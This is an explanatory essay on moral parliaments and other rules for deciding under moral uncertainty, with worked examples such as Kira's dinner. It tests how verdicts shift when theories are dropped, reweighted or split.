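# How much a moral parliament's verdicts depend on which theories are seated

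## How a moral parliament reaches a verdict

A moral parliament is a procedure for deciding what to do when one does not know which ethical theory is correct. Each theory that seems at all plausible gets delegates in an imaginary assembly, in proportion to how probable one thinks it is, and the delegates negotiate and then vote. Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2009, based on joint work with Toby Ord. Philosophers have since compared it with other methods for deciding under moral uncertainty, some of which are parliaments with different voting rules.

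A moral parliament is meant to deal with moral uncertainty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles rather than about morally relevant facts. A person who knew exactly how much a pig suffers in a slaughterhouse could still be unsure whether its suffering matters morally. Her credence in a moral theory is the probability she gives to its being correct. Catholic theologians argued about such cases in the seventeenth century, when the Jansenists wanted people to avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong and the Jesuits were more permissive. Philosophers returned to the question late in the twentieth century. A moral parliament is useful only if a person's moral uncertainty affects what she ought to do, which some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman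 and Brian Hedden, deny. They think that what she ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever she believes about them.

### The proposal

Someone who is unsure about the facts can weight each possible outcome by its probability and choose the act with the best average. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, doubted that this works for moral theories, since under many of them it is not always right to maximise such an average. Even theories that judge acts only by their consequences are hard to combine. Suppose that creating a new person, who is happy but less happy than everyone else, adds 5 units to total happiness and lowers average happiness by 2. Under total utilitarianism we should maximise the sum of happiness, and under average utilitarianism the mean. Someone unsure which theory is right has no evident way to weigh the gain of 5 in the total against the loss of 2 in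 the average.

Bostrom offered the parliament as a metaphor that seemed roughly right. The delegates bargain with one another for support on various issues and then vote. They act as if the decision will be made by lottery, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, but unknown to them, the option with the most votes always wins. A bloc of 51 delegates out of 100 would need nobody else's agreement under ordinary majority voting, but delegates who expect a lottery think every vote against them lowers their chance of winning, so even a large bloc has a reason to bargain with small ones. Because the option with the most votes actually wins, the decision maker doesn't leave a moral choice to luck. In Bostrom's example, a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism would live mostly selfishly but might give some income to research on existential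 risks, because the utilitarian delegates would yield on other issues to win on that one.

Bostrom admitted in a follow-up comment that the model had no rule for setting the agenda and did not fully specify its assumption that delegates do not blackmail each other. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the comment.

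Newberry and Ord (2021) give a fuller account in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, where an option is appropriate for a person if her moral parliament endorses it. In the simplest case, a theory gets one of a hundred delegates for each percentage point of credence the person has in it. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which each delegate casts one vote on each motion and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Before voting, the delegates may trade support across motions, introduce new options or agree on a compromise. Newberry and Ord keep Bostrom's twist, in which the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes wins. They hold this specification tentatively and regard the moral parliament as a family of procedures, since different voting methods yield different parliaments.

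### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord test the rival approaches on a small case in which Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most, then the linguine, then the curry. She divides her credence among four views. Human Welfare is a form of utilitarianism on which only human welfare matters. Vertebrate Welfare also counts the welfare of pigs but treats that of clams as negligible, and Animal Welfare counts the welfare of clams as well. No Pork is a deontological view, meaning that it judges acts by whether they break a rule, and its rule is never to eat pork.

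| View | Kira's credence | What she may order |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | only the pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | only the linguine |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | only the curry |
| No Pork | 20% | the linguine or the curry |

My Favourite Theory is the rule of doing whatever the theory with the highest credence permits. Human Welfare has the highest credence and permits only the pie, so Kira orders the pie, although she is 60% confident that this is wrong.

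Under My Favourite Option, one chooses the option most likely to be permissible, given all one's credences. So Kira adds up the credence behind each dish. The pie has 40%, the linguine has 30% plus 20%, and the curry has 10% plus 20%. The linguine wins with 50%.

Neither rule takes account of how much is at stake. On Human Welfare, the choice only makes one meal a little more or less enjoyable, while on the other three views it can involve slaughtering creatures that matter or breaking an absolute prohibition. Maximising expected choiceworthiness does account for these differences. An option's choiceworthiness is a score for how strongly a theory favours it, and the rule picks the option with the highest credence-weighted average. Kira's case doesn't include these scores, but Newberry and Ord think the curry would plausibly win, and invented figures show why. Suppose each step down in Kira's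 enjoyment subtracts 1 point on the three welfare views, harm to pigs or to clams subtracts 50 points on any view that counts it, and breaking the pork rule subtracts 100. The pie then averages −40, the linguine −5.8 and the curry −1.6. The linguine would win, however, if harm to clams subtracted fewer than 8 points.

The four views have 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates. Sixty delegates firmly oppose the pie. The ten from Animal Welfare object just as strongly to the linguine, and nobody objects strongly to the curry, though few would put it first. Because the delegates believe that each vote for an option raises its chance of winning a lottery, those who strongly oppose an option have an incentive to talk others out of voting for it. Newberry and Ord conclude that the parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry.

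That conclusion depends on what the delegates have to trade. Before any deal, the curry has ten votes from Animal Welfare and at most twenty from No Pork, whose delegates find the linguine equally acceptable. Human Welfare ranks the curry last, so its forty delegates would lose by agreeing to it if this dinner were the only motion. Vertebrate Welfare's thirty delegates prefer the linguine. For the curry to win, at least one of these two blocs needs something in return, such as support on another motion that matters more to it. A participant in the LessWrong discussion described a starker case with a single decision and two theories. The slightly more probable theory ranks option A just above option B, and the other ranks A far below B. The parliament chooses A because the losing delegates have nothing to offer. Newberry and Ord call their parliament only somewhat sensitive to stakes, and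 they point out that delegates can use their influence where it matters most only if the parliament considers several decisions together.

How many decisions the parliament bundles together therefore matters. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates and rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B respectively. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so pairwise votes produce a cycle. Newberry and Ord regard this as a major theoretical defect. Bundling a whole life's choices into one decision would remove the bad sequences of choices that result, but nobody could work out what the parliament would decide.

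### Other rules for combining the theories

Newberry and Ord also redescribe the older rules as parliaments. My Favourite Theory gives the largest party absolute power. My Favourite Option is a form of approval voting without deals or tactics, and maximising expected choiceworthiness corresponds to a vote in which every delegate scores every option and the highest total wins. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has built a software parliament for dividing charitable budgets, describes several further rules in *Metanormative Methods*.

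In **approval voting**, each delegate approves every option that is good enough by her theory's standards, and the option with the most approvals wins. The Rethink Priorities software sets the default threshold for "good enough" at 80% of the value the delegate would get from her ideal division of the money.

**Ranked choice voting** starts by counting first preferences. If no option has a majority, the one with the fewest votes drops out and its votes pass to the next option on each ballot. This repeats until some option has a majority. An option that everybody ranks second and nobody ranks first drops out immediately.

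A **Borda vote** uses each theory's whole ranking of the options. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) defends a version for theories that rank options without measuring the distance between them. An option's score on one theory is the number of options below it minus the number above it, and its total is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the credence in the theory. In the book's example, a judge is confident that a defendant is innocent but knows that an acquittal will start a deadly riot. She can convict, call a retrial or acquit. A utilitarian view with 35% credence ranks the options in that order. Common-sense morality, with 34%, puts the retrial first and conviction last, and a deontological view with 31% puts acquittal first and conviction last. Conviction scores −0.60, acquittal −0.08 and the retrial 0.68, so the retrial wins. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite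 Option would both have her convict, because neither takes into account that the retrial is at least second best on every view. With the rankings that Kira's case suggests, the linguine wins a Borda vote and the lentil curry finishes last or joint last, because the largest bloc ranks it at the bottom.

**Maximin** finds the lowest score that any theory gives each option and picks the option for which that score is highest. The size of a theory's credence doesn't matter, so a theory with very little credence can decide the verdict if it gives an option a low enough score. On the invented figures for Kira's dinner, maximin picks the curry.

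The remaining rules are better suited to dividing a budget than to choosing a dinner. A **moral marketplace** divides the money among theories in proportion to their weights and spends each share as that theory recommends. If Jane has 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and 40% in one that favours local soup kitchens, she gives 60% of her fortune to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens. Rethink Priorities uses the name for this plain division. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the same division but let the theories' representatives make contracts with each other, which can change the outcome completely. In another of their cases, Jane's credence is split equally between total utilitarianism, which here favours a fertility charity, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is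 wrong and favours a contraception charity. If half the money goes to each charity, the two gifts cancel out. Both theories assign some value to malaria nets, so both do better if their representatives agree to spend all the money on nets.

**Nash bargaining**, named after the mathematician John Nash, states which contract the parties would reach. It begins from a disagreement point, meaning what happens if they fail to agree, and selects the option that maximises the product of everyone's gains over that point. In Jane's case the even split between fertility and contraception is worth 0 to both sides and the nets are worth 3 to each, a product of 9, which no other division of the money beats. The product favours even gains: 4 and 4 multiply to 16, whereas 2 and 6 multiply to only 12. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, bring credences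 in as exponents. For two theories with credences p₁ and p₂, their rule chooses the option a that maximises

(u₁(a) − u₁(d))^p₁ × (u₂(a) − u₂(d))^p₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the theories' choiceworthiness functions and d is the disagreement point. There is no fact about what moral theories would do if talks broke down, so whoever applies the rule has to choose d. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the worst result available to each theory and a lottery in which each theory gets its way with a probability equal to its credence. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the proportional division of the budget. Where the choice is indivisible, they give each theory a lottery ticket instead, and they leave open whether to hold the draw or simply to take the most probable option.

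### What can change, and how to measure the effect

Two parliaments that face the same options can differ in their roster (the list of theories with delegates), the weights of those theories, how each theory is represented, and the aggregation rule that turns the delegates' judgments into a verdict. In the example of Kira's dinner, the same four views with the same credences lead to the pie, the linguine or the curry, depending on the aggregation rule.

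The theories' weights can change while the seated theories stay the same. New arguments may raise a person's credence in one theory, or she may adjust her credences to the context of a decision. *Accounting for Context* (2026) finds that if context can shift the credences to any values, some otherwise responsive rules violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires a verdict to respect unanimity among the theories.

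Representation covers every choice made in turning a seated theory into the numbers or rankings that its delegates bring to the vote. The figure for harm to clams was one such choice, and the scale is another. Rethink Priorities observes that stretching only one theory's scores increases its influence on expected choiceworthiness, even though its ranking of the options doesn't change. Some theories only rank options. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord take Kant's ethics to rank murder below lying, and lying below a failure to help, without any measure of the gaps. Rules that need no common scale avoid this problem but have drawbacks. Gustafsson once defended one of these rules, My Favourite Theory, but gave up that defence in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* because the rule can prescribe a series of choices that is worse in expectation than the opposite series according to every theory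 the person finds credible. He argues that My Favourite Option and the Borda vote have the same flaw.

Three measures can be used to compare how far a verdict depends on the roster and the weights. The leave-one-out test removes one theory at a time, scales up the remaining weights in proportion so that they total 100%, and checks whether the verdict changes. Without Human Welfare, Kira's other views would rise to 50%, about 17% and about 33%, and My Favourite Theory would switch from the pie to the linguine. Rescaling in proportion is a convention, and someone who gives up on Animal Welfare might well move all of that credence to Vertebrate Welfare, the most similar theory.

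The flip threshold is the weight of a theory at which the winning option changes, with the other theories keeping their proportions. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' numerical example, Jane chooses between deworming and soup kitchens, and each of her theories holds that a dollar does five times as much good at its favoured charity as at the other. If she has 60% credence in the theory that favours deworming, she maximises expected choiceworthiness by giving her whole fortune to deworming. The flip threshold is 50%, and at 49% the whole fortune goes to soup kitchens. The moral marketplace has no such threshold in this case, because the same change in credence would only reduce deworming's share from 60% to 49%. For rules that divide a budget, the useful quantity is therefore how much money moves.

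Splitting a theory means replacing one entry on the roster with two or more variants that divide its credence among them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe Sophie, who has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a non-consequentialist view, and who must decide whether to kill one person to save ten. Under My Favourite Theory, she should kill the one. She then learns that her utilitarianism covers two slightly different versions, and she gives 30% credence to each. Both permit the killing, so she is still 60% confident that it is permissible, but her favourite theory is now the non-consequentialist view, which forbids it.

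## Four views of how much the choice of theories matters

Sophie's verdict changed only because she began to count utilitarianism as two theories. Writers on moral parliaments disagree about how typical her case is. Some think the choice of theories largely determines the outcome. Rethink Priorities considers the aggregation rule and factual assumptions at least as important, while Newberry and Ord expect a well-designed parliament to be fairly stable. One can also regard dependence on the choice of theories as intended, because a moral parliament is supposed to turn someone's credences into a decision.

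### The roster largely settles the outcome

A theory without delegates has no vote, and the other delegates may have no reason to raise its concerns. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) presents software in which language models argue and vote as adherents of ethical theories or as stakeholders such as a nurse. Zohny warns that the choice of participants "inherently frames the discourse". When Zohny replaced two of the six participants, the same policy won, but with different supporters and arguments. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny goes further, saying that the choice of personas "drives everything". For example, a panel without an indigenous health advocate might never discuss certain injustices. Hospital ethics committees have a similar problem, since each meets with only one membership and nobody finds out what another would have recommended.

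Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a collective procedure cannot settle who takes part in it. Baum is writing about machines that would act on the combined ethical views of society. Their designers have to decide whose views count, which Baum calls standing, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them. Participants can vote to admit others, as men did when they gave women the vote in the United States and other countries, but somebody must choose the first participants. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) draws on Baum's work and also concludes that such procedures seem unable to settle these questions.

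Excluding people from a decision can harm them. If a self-driving car learns its driving style from its occupants, they gain from a fast journey, while the pollution harms people who have no say in how the car drives. Baum thinks some exclusions are more serious than others. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, but leaving children out may do little harm as long as their parents take part, because parents care a great deal about their children's success. Future generations are at greater risk, since people tend to value distant events less than present ones.

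Theories hold the seats in a moral parliament, so pigs, clams and future people count only if some seated theory counts them. Baum's contrast between children and future generations therefore suggests that removing a theory matters most when no other seated theory shares its concern. Several of Kira's views count against the pork pie, but only Animal Welfare counts against harming clams. Without its ten delegates, the remaining delegates would all rank the linguine at least as high as the curry, so the curry, which Newberry and Ord expected to win, would have no chance.

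Zohny suggests that software could propose missing participants, such as a deontologist when a debate leans heavily towards utilitarian arguments. The software would need a standard for which views a debate should include, and whoever set that standard would face Baum's problem again.

### The rule and the facts matter at least as much

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, agree with Seth Baum that standing is a moral choice, but they consider the choice of aggregation procedure the most important one. In their example, a content moderation system must decide whether to censor the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child and is also a historical document. If censoring it scores 3 moral points and leaving it up scores 4, a rule that permits any option with a positive score permits both. Given the same moral considerations,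 a rule that puts preserving history first permits only leaving it up.

In a Rethink Priorities example with rival theories, a village wants to clear a forest for grazing land because it cannot feed its growing population, but the forest is the only habitat of an endangered monkey species. The decision-maker has 40% credence in a theory of justice that requires a minimum of welfare for every individual of any species, which implies that she should keep the forest. She has 30% credence in a utilitarianism that counts all species equally and 30% in a view that gives priority to the worst-off humans, and both imply that she should clear it. She would keep the forest if she used My Favourite Theory, since the theory of justice has the most credence, but clear it if she used My Favourite Option, since clearing has 60% of her credence in total.

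Removing the view that gives priority to the worst-off humans raises the theory of justice to about 57%, and both rules then favour keeping the forest. This reverses the verdict of My Favourite Option but not that of My Favourite Theory. A factual discovery could do the same without changing the roster or the weights. The utilitarian view favours clearing the forest only because the villagers would gain more welfare than the monkeys would lose. If there turned out to be many more monkeys, or if the villagers could easily get food elsewhere, the utilitarian delegates would change sides and 70% of the credence would support keeping the forest.

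Rethink Priorities found that its simulated parliament's recommended division of a charitable budget varied dramatically with the aggregation rule. Given the worldviews popular in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, it also considers the key empirical uncertainties at least as important as moral uncertainty. Many people in the movement are consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, so a project that turns out to be larger or safer than expected rises in most of their rankings.

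Some worldviews don't respond in this way. On person-affecting consequentialism, as Rethink Priorities defines it, only people who exist now matter, so a higher estimate of the value of the distant future doesn't change how it ranks a project to prevent human extinction. If this worldview has the most credence, the project's ranking under My Favourite Theory won't change either. The project will rate higher under maximising expected choiceworthiness, because other worldviews now give it much higher scores. Rethink Priorities therefore calls it "too hasty" to conclude that facts overwhelm moral uncertainty. That conclusion also assumes a particular set of worldviews in the parliament. With fewer consequentialists, the size of a project's effects would probably matter less.

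If this view is right, removing one theory will often change the verdict less than switching to another rule or revising an important estimate would. Whether removing it has any effect will depend on the rule.

### A well-designed parliament is fairly stable

Newberry and Ord give reasons to expect less volatility from their version of the parliament. The first is that an improbable theory has little power in it. A person might give a one-in-a-thousand chance to a theory on which killing an insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. If they expect a long drive to kill two thousand insects, maximising expected choiceworthiness treats the drive as being as bad as two human deaths. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. In the parliament, the same theory gets one delegate in a thousand, however high the stakes are according to that theory. Removing the theory could greatly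 change what the person ought to do under expected choiceworthiness, but it would rarely change the parliament's decision.

Compromise also makes verdicts more stable. Suppose that option A scores 10 on one theory and 1 on another, option B scores 1 and 10, and a compromise C scores 8 on both. If each theory has half the delegates, a lottery between A and B is worth 5.5 to each side, so both gain by voting for C. This holds as long as the first theory has between about 22% and 78% of the delegates, so changing its share within that range need not alter the verdict.

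Maximising expected choiceworthiness also picks C over exactly this range, but only if the two theories' scores share a scale. If the second theory's scores were all ten times as large, the rule would pick C only when the first theory had between about 74% and 97% of the credence. The parliament's range would not change, because each delegate compares the options using only her own theory's scores.

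Newberry and Ord make a stronger but less secure claim about compromise. If C scores 5 on both theories, maximising expected choiceworthiness never selects it, however credence is divided, because either A or B always averages at least 5.5. They think a parliament could still settle on this kind of compromise, and they find it intuitively better than two options that are each barely acceptable to one side. But however the seats are divided, at least one side expects more than 5 from the lottery, and would refuse the deal if its delegates simply maximised their expected score. The parliament would reach the compromise only if the delegates disliked gambling or cared about fairness to each other.

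Their last reason is that relabelling theories changes nothing. Ninety utilitarian delegates have the same influence in one party as in ten parties of nine, if all ten varieties of utilitarianism have the same views on the choice. This avoids what happened to Sophie under My Favourite Theory.

The proviso matters. When Bostrom first posted the idea of a parliament, a reader described a case in which the delegates' false belief in a lottery works against them. Suppose nine varieties of utilitarianism have nine delegates each, and each variety slightly prefers a different option. The other nineteen delegates are egoists, who want something all the utilitarians consider terrible. The utilitarians believe the egoists' option has a 19% chance however they split their own 81 votes, so they see no need to agree on a single candidate. Each variety votes for its favourite, and the egoists' option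 wins with nineteen votes against nine for each of the others. A utilitarian bloc that did not distinguish between the nine options would have won easily.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge other drawbacks. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to empirical uncertainty is either too reckless, too timid or inconsistent across different choices. They regard the cycles that can arise in a parliament as almost a necessary consequence of avoiding fanaticism. They also concede that political theorists have no agreed model of a good parliament, and that specifying the moral parliament fully may be about as hard as solving the problem of ideal government. Their argument for stability therefore applies to one tentative design. Under that design, removing a theory with few delegates should usually change little, and removing one with many may shift the compromise without letting a rival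 theory decide everything.

### Do rival theories agree anyway?

If rival theories mostly recommend the same acts, the choice of theories matters less under any reasonable decision rule. Derek Parfit argued for such agreement in *On What Matters* (2011), and *Are We climbing the same mountain?* (Crisp 2020) sets out the steps. Parfit begins with a revised Kantian test, on which an act is wrong if it breaks a principle whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. He argues that the only principles that pass are those whose general acceptance would make things go best. Rule consequentialism, on which people should follow the rules with the best consequences, leads to the same principles. Since these are the only principles everyone could rationally choose, nobody could reasonably reject them, so they also pass the test in T. M. Scanlon's contractualism.

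Parfit called the combined theory the Triple Theory and described Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists as "climbing the same mountain on different sides". If he is right, delegates for the three theories in a moral parliament would always agree about which acts are wrong, and giving one theory's seats to the other two would not change those verdicts.

Critics have attacked both the argument and its scope. *Climb every mountain?* (*Ratio*, 2009) argues that it is unsound, partly because Parfit misunderstood how rule consequentialism should deal with different levels of acceptance of its ideal code. The reviewer of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that Parfit relies on assumptions about reasons, rationality and value that he does not defend on Kantian grounds, so Kantians who reject those assumptions can still disagree with rule consequentialists.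 On this reading, Parfit has shown that a principle many Kantians do not hold leads to the same conclusions as rule consequentialism. A person deciding which theories to seat would need to know whether the Kantian theory she has credence in is Parfit's version or Kant's.

Crisp allows that egoists, consequentialists and deontologists could agree in practice. A deontologist might forbid lying on principle, a consequentialist because honesty is the best strategy for increasing welfare, and an egoist because liars suffer guilt and punishment. Crisp thinks such universal agreement will be very rare. He points out that rule consequentialism has been much less popular among consequentialists than act consequentialism, which judges each act directly by its results. The Triple Theory includes neither act consequentialism nor egoism, and egoism had 90% of the credence in Bostrom's example.

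Philosophers can also produce agreement by rewriting one theory in the form of another. In Crisp's example, a duty to keep promises becomes a requirement to avoid acts whose consequences include having broken a promise. *Underdetermination in Normative Ethics* examines whether such rewriting shows that verdicts about cases generally leave open which theory is correct. For Crisp, the rewritten principle gives a different explanation of why promises matter, so the theories still disagree philosophically. In a vote, only the delegates' choices count, and delegates for a theory and for its rewritten counterpart would choose alike. But philosophers design the counterpart to match the original, so its existence is no evidence that a Kantian and a utilitarian would agree about ventilators or animal farming.

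Even full agreement among the theories guarantees a stable verdict only if the aggregation rule preserves that agreement, and some rules don't when credences vary with context. *Accounting for Context* interprets this failure as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. In an invented example, one theory scores two options at 10 and 9, and another scores them at 2 and 1, so both prefer the first option. The first option comes up in a context where the second theory has 90% of the credence, and the second option comes up in a context where the first theory has 90%. Weighted by credence, the option that both theories prefer averages 2.8, and the other averages 8.2.

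### The verdict is supposed to depend on credences

Newberry and Ord describe the problem of moral uncertainty as how to rank a person's options "for any given set of credences". Bostrom's proportional seats and the proportional budgets of Kaczmarek and colleagues also assume that verdicts should depend on credences. On all these accounts, a parliament fails if it reaches the same verdict whatever a person believes. Rethink Priorities similarly objects that, under My Favourite Theory, a person acts the same way whether she is certain of a worldview or only slightly more confident in it than in several others.

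On this view, removing a theory shows what the verdict would be for someone who gives it no credence. If Kira became certain that clams do not matter, her parliament should switch from the curry to the linguine, but it should not switch just because whoever drew up the roster forgot Animal Welfare. The argument therefore justifies letting verdicts depend on credences, but not on oversights or on how finely someone divides utilitarianism. It is also harder to apply to a hospital or a charity than to one person, because members have different credences and someone must decide whose to use, which is again Baum's question of standing.

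The argument so far assumes that one theory might be correct. When Rethink Priorities released its software, a forum commenter suggested that many people would want to use a moral parliament even if they already knew every relevant moral consideration. If there are no objective moral truths, as moral anti-realism holds, the commenter wrote, a person may never find that reflection makes the answer obvious. A parliament could then help her decide between values that still attract her. The developers agreed that the approach could be useful in that case, and said they had taken the language of uncertainty from the existing literature.

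If there is no correct theory, the weights cannot be probabilities of correctness. Readers of Bostrom's post asked what it would mean for a moral system to be correct and why anyone should call the weights probabilities. An anti-realist could treat them as measures of how strongly she is drawn to each theory. She would then have no reason to worry that the verdict changes with the weights, but she would also find it harder to say when a weight is mistaken. She might also need fewer seats. One of the developers remarked in the same discussion that it is much more reasonable to be highly confident about one's own values than about objective moral norms.

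### Where the views part

Some of these disagreements are about how the rules behave, and calculation can largely resolve them. It can show whether splitting a theory changes a Borda vote, or how much credence a fanatical theory needs before it controls expected choiceworthiness. The size of the effects in realistic cases is an empirical question. One could remove each theory in turn from a simulated parliament, then keep the roster fixed while changing the rule or the factual estimates, and compare how much the verdicts change. If removing minor theories often changed the result under a rule that encourages bargaining, that would weaken Newberry and Ord's position.

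Panels of language models could provide further evidence, but only if the models argue and vote as real adherents of their theories would. Zohny suggests that the same policy may have won both debates because of a bias in the underlying model. If so, the repeated result would provide little evidence about the theories.

No experiment can decide what objectivity requires. People who think verdicts are meant to depend on credences may be satisfied if everyone with the same credences gets the same verdict. This is not enough for Zohny and Baum, who worry about parties that nobody thought to include, since everyone might apply the same procedure correctly to a list that is missing the same party.

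## What dropping, reweighting or splitting a theory does under each rule

The table reruns Kira's dinner under five rules, leaving out one view at a time and scaling the remaining credences up to 100%. It uses the invented scores from earlier, which subtract 1 point for each step down in Kira's enjoyment, 50 for harm to an animal that counts and 100 for breaking the pork rule. On these scores, Animal Welfare ranks the pie just above the linguine because both dishes harm an animal and Kira enjoys the pie more.

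| Views seated | My Favourite Theory | My Favourite Option | Borda vote | Expected choiceworthiness | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | pie | linguine | linguine | curry | curry |
| Without Human Welfare (40%) | linguine | linguine | linguine | curry | curry |
| Without Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | pie | pie | pie | curry | curry |
| Without Animal Welfare (10%) | pie | linguine | linguine | linguine | linguine |
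| Without No Pork (20%) | pie | pie | linguine | curry | curry |

Each rule's verdict changes when at least one view is removed, but which view depends on the rule. A view's credence is a poor guide to how many verdicts its removal changes. Removing Human Welfare, which has the most credence, changes only the verdict of My Favourite Theory, while removing Animal Welfare, which has the least, changes the verdicts of both rules that take account of how bad an option is.

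Under My Favourite Option, views with 50% of the credence permit the linguine and views with 40% permit the pie. Removing a view puts the pie ahead only if that view permits the linguine but not the pie, and has more credence than the ten-point gap. Vertebrate Welfare and No Pork both qualify. Removing Vertebrate Welfare leaves the pie with about 57%, the curry with 43% and the linguine with 29%. Removing No Pork leaves the pie with 50% and the linguine with 37.5%. The Borda vote still picks the linguine when No Pork is removed, because Human Welfare ranks the linguine second and Vertebrate Welfare ranks the pie last.

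The bargaining parliament is harder to rerun because its verdict depends on deals between delegates. The curry has no chance if Animal Welfare is dropped, but the outcome is unclear if Human Welfare is dropped instead. Vertebrate Welfare's thirty delegates want the linguine, Animal Welfare's ten want the curry, and No Pork's twenty don't mind which of the two wins. Even if all twenty sided with Animal Welfare, the vote would be tied.

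The switch to the pie in the last row also depends on proportional rescaling, which gives half of No Pork's credence to Human Welfare. If all 20 of No Pork's points went to Vertebrate Welfare instead, the linguine would keep its 50% under My Favourite Option and the pie would stay at 40%.

### How much credence it takes to change a verdict

People revise their credence in a theory more often than they abandon it. Under My Favourite Option, each percentage point of credence moved from Vertebrate Welfare to Human Welfare also moves a point from the linguine to the pie, so the pie wins once more than 5 points have moved. If the points go to Animal Welfare instead, all three dishes tie at 40% after 10 points, and the curry wins after that. If Human Welfare draws credence from the other three views in proportion to their shares, the pie wins once credence in Human Welfare exceeds about 45.5%.

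For maximising expected choiceworthiness there is a general formula. Take two options, X and Y, and let dᵢ be theory i's score for X minus its score for Y. The rule favours X over Y when the sum of wᵢdᵢ over all the theories is positive, where wᵢ is the theory's weight. The verdict flips where the sum is zero, so theory k's threshold weight is

wₖ = −(sum of wᵢdᵢ over the other theories) / dₖ

The other theories keep their existing weights here, so the weights may no longer add up to 100%. Dividing wₖ by the new total turns it into a percentage. If dₖ is zero, the theory's weight doesn't affect which of the two options wins. If the formula gives a negative number, the theory favors the same option as the others do on balance, and no amount of credence in it can reverse the result.

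The curry scores 1 lower than the linguine under Human Welfare and Vertebrate Welfare, 49 higher under Animal Welfare, and the same under No Pork. The views other than Animal Welfare contribute −0.4 − 0.3 = −0.7, so the threshold weight for Animal Welfare is 0.7/49, or about 0.014, which is 1.6% of the new total. Kira's 10% credence in Animal Welfare is more than six times that share. Human Welfare would have to rise from 40% to about 88% before the linguine beat the curry, and to about 98% before the pie beat both.

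A verdict that flips after a small change in credence can lead to worse results for someone who expects her credences to change. Gustafsson describes a person who is evenly divided between two theories and about to read a new argument that will favour one of them, though she doesn't know which. Suppose the argument will raise her credence in the favoured theory to 60% and lower her credence in the other to 40%. She will then choose between a first option worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a second option worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she will always take the first option. But whichever theory is true, she should now expect the argument to favour it with a probability of only 60%, so on either theory this plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always taking the second option is worth 4. Expected choiceworthiness recommends the second option, because the first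 has higher expected value only if her credence in the favoured theory is above 75%. The normalised rules discussed below follow the 60% theory and so have the same problem as My Favourite Theory.

The effect of reweighting can also depend on whether a parliament makes one decision or several. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained software agents on simple grid versions of the trolley problem. A trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, and deontology counts only harm that the agent causes. In one set-up, a voting agent for each theory had a budget of votes and learned to use it tactically. When there was only one trolley, the theory with more credence always prevailed, even if X was very large, because each voting agent used all its votes. When the same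 budget had to last for two trolleys, and the voting agents did not know how many people the second would threaten, the number of people on the first track began to matter. This supports Newberry and Ord's claim that a parliament needs several decisions before its delegates can use their influence where the stakes are highest. The evidence is limited, because Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once and the voting agents often failed to settle on a stable strategy.

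### When a theory with 1% of the credence decides

If one theory has 1% of the credence and ranks X above Y, while every other theory ranks Y above X by one point, the others together give Y a lead of 0.99 points. X then wins if the first theory ranks it more than 99 points above Y. In general, a theory whose stakes are s times each other theory's needs a credence of more than 1/(1 + s) to outweigh the others combined.

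MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, apply this kind of reasoning to Peter Singer's argument that not giving much of one's income to people in extreme poverty is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. They estimate that doing as much good as saving a child's life costs about $3,400. It would clearly be wrong to let a child drown to save that sum, and they think it would still be wrong if the money bought only a one in ten chance of a rescue. At one in a hundred they are much less sure. So if Singer is right, keeping the money is at least ten times as bad as giving it away would be if he is wrong, but perhaps not a hundred times as bad. MacAskill and Ord conclude that a person with at least 10% credence in Singer's view should give, and a person with less than 1% may keep the money. (The exact thresholds for ratios of 10 and 100 are 9.1% and 0.99%.)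 The example shows that a theory with modest credence can reasonably decide a question, and that estimates of the stakes are rough.

The rule becomes much harder to defend if a theory's stakes have no limit. In another of MacAskill and Ord's cases, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.9 units, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is never permissible. If that makes lying infinitely bad, the flip threshold is zero and Doug must tell the truth however little credence he has in absolutism. He should also have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. With both theories seated, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is undefined, so the rule gives no verdict.

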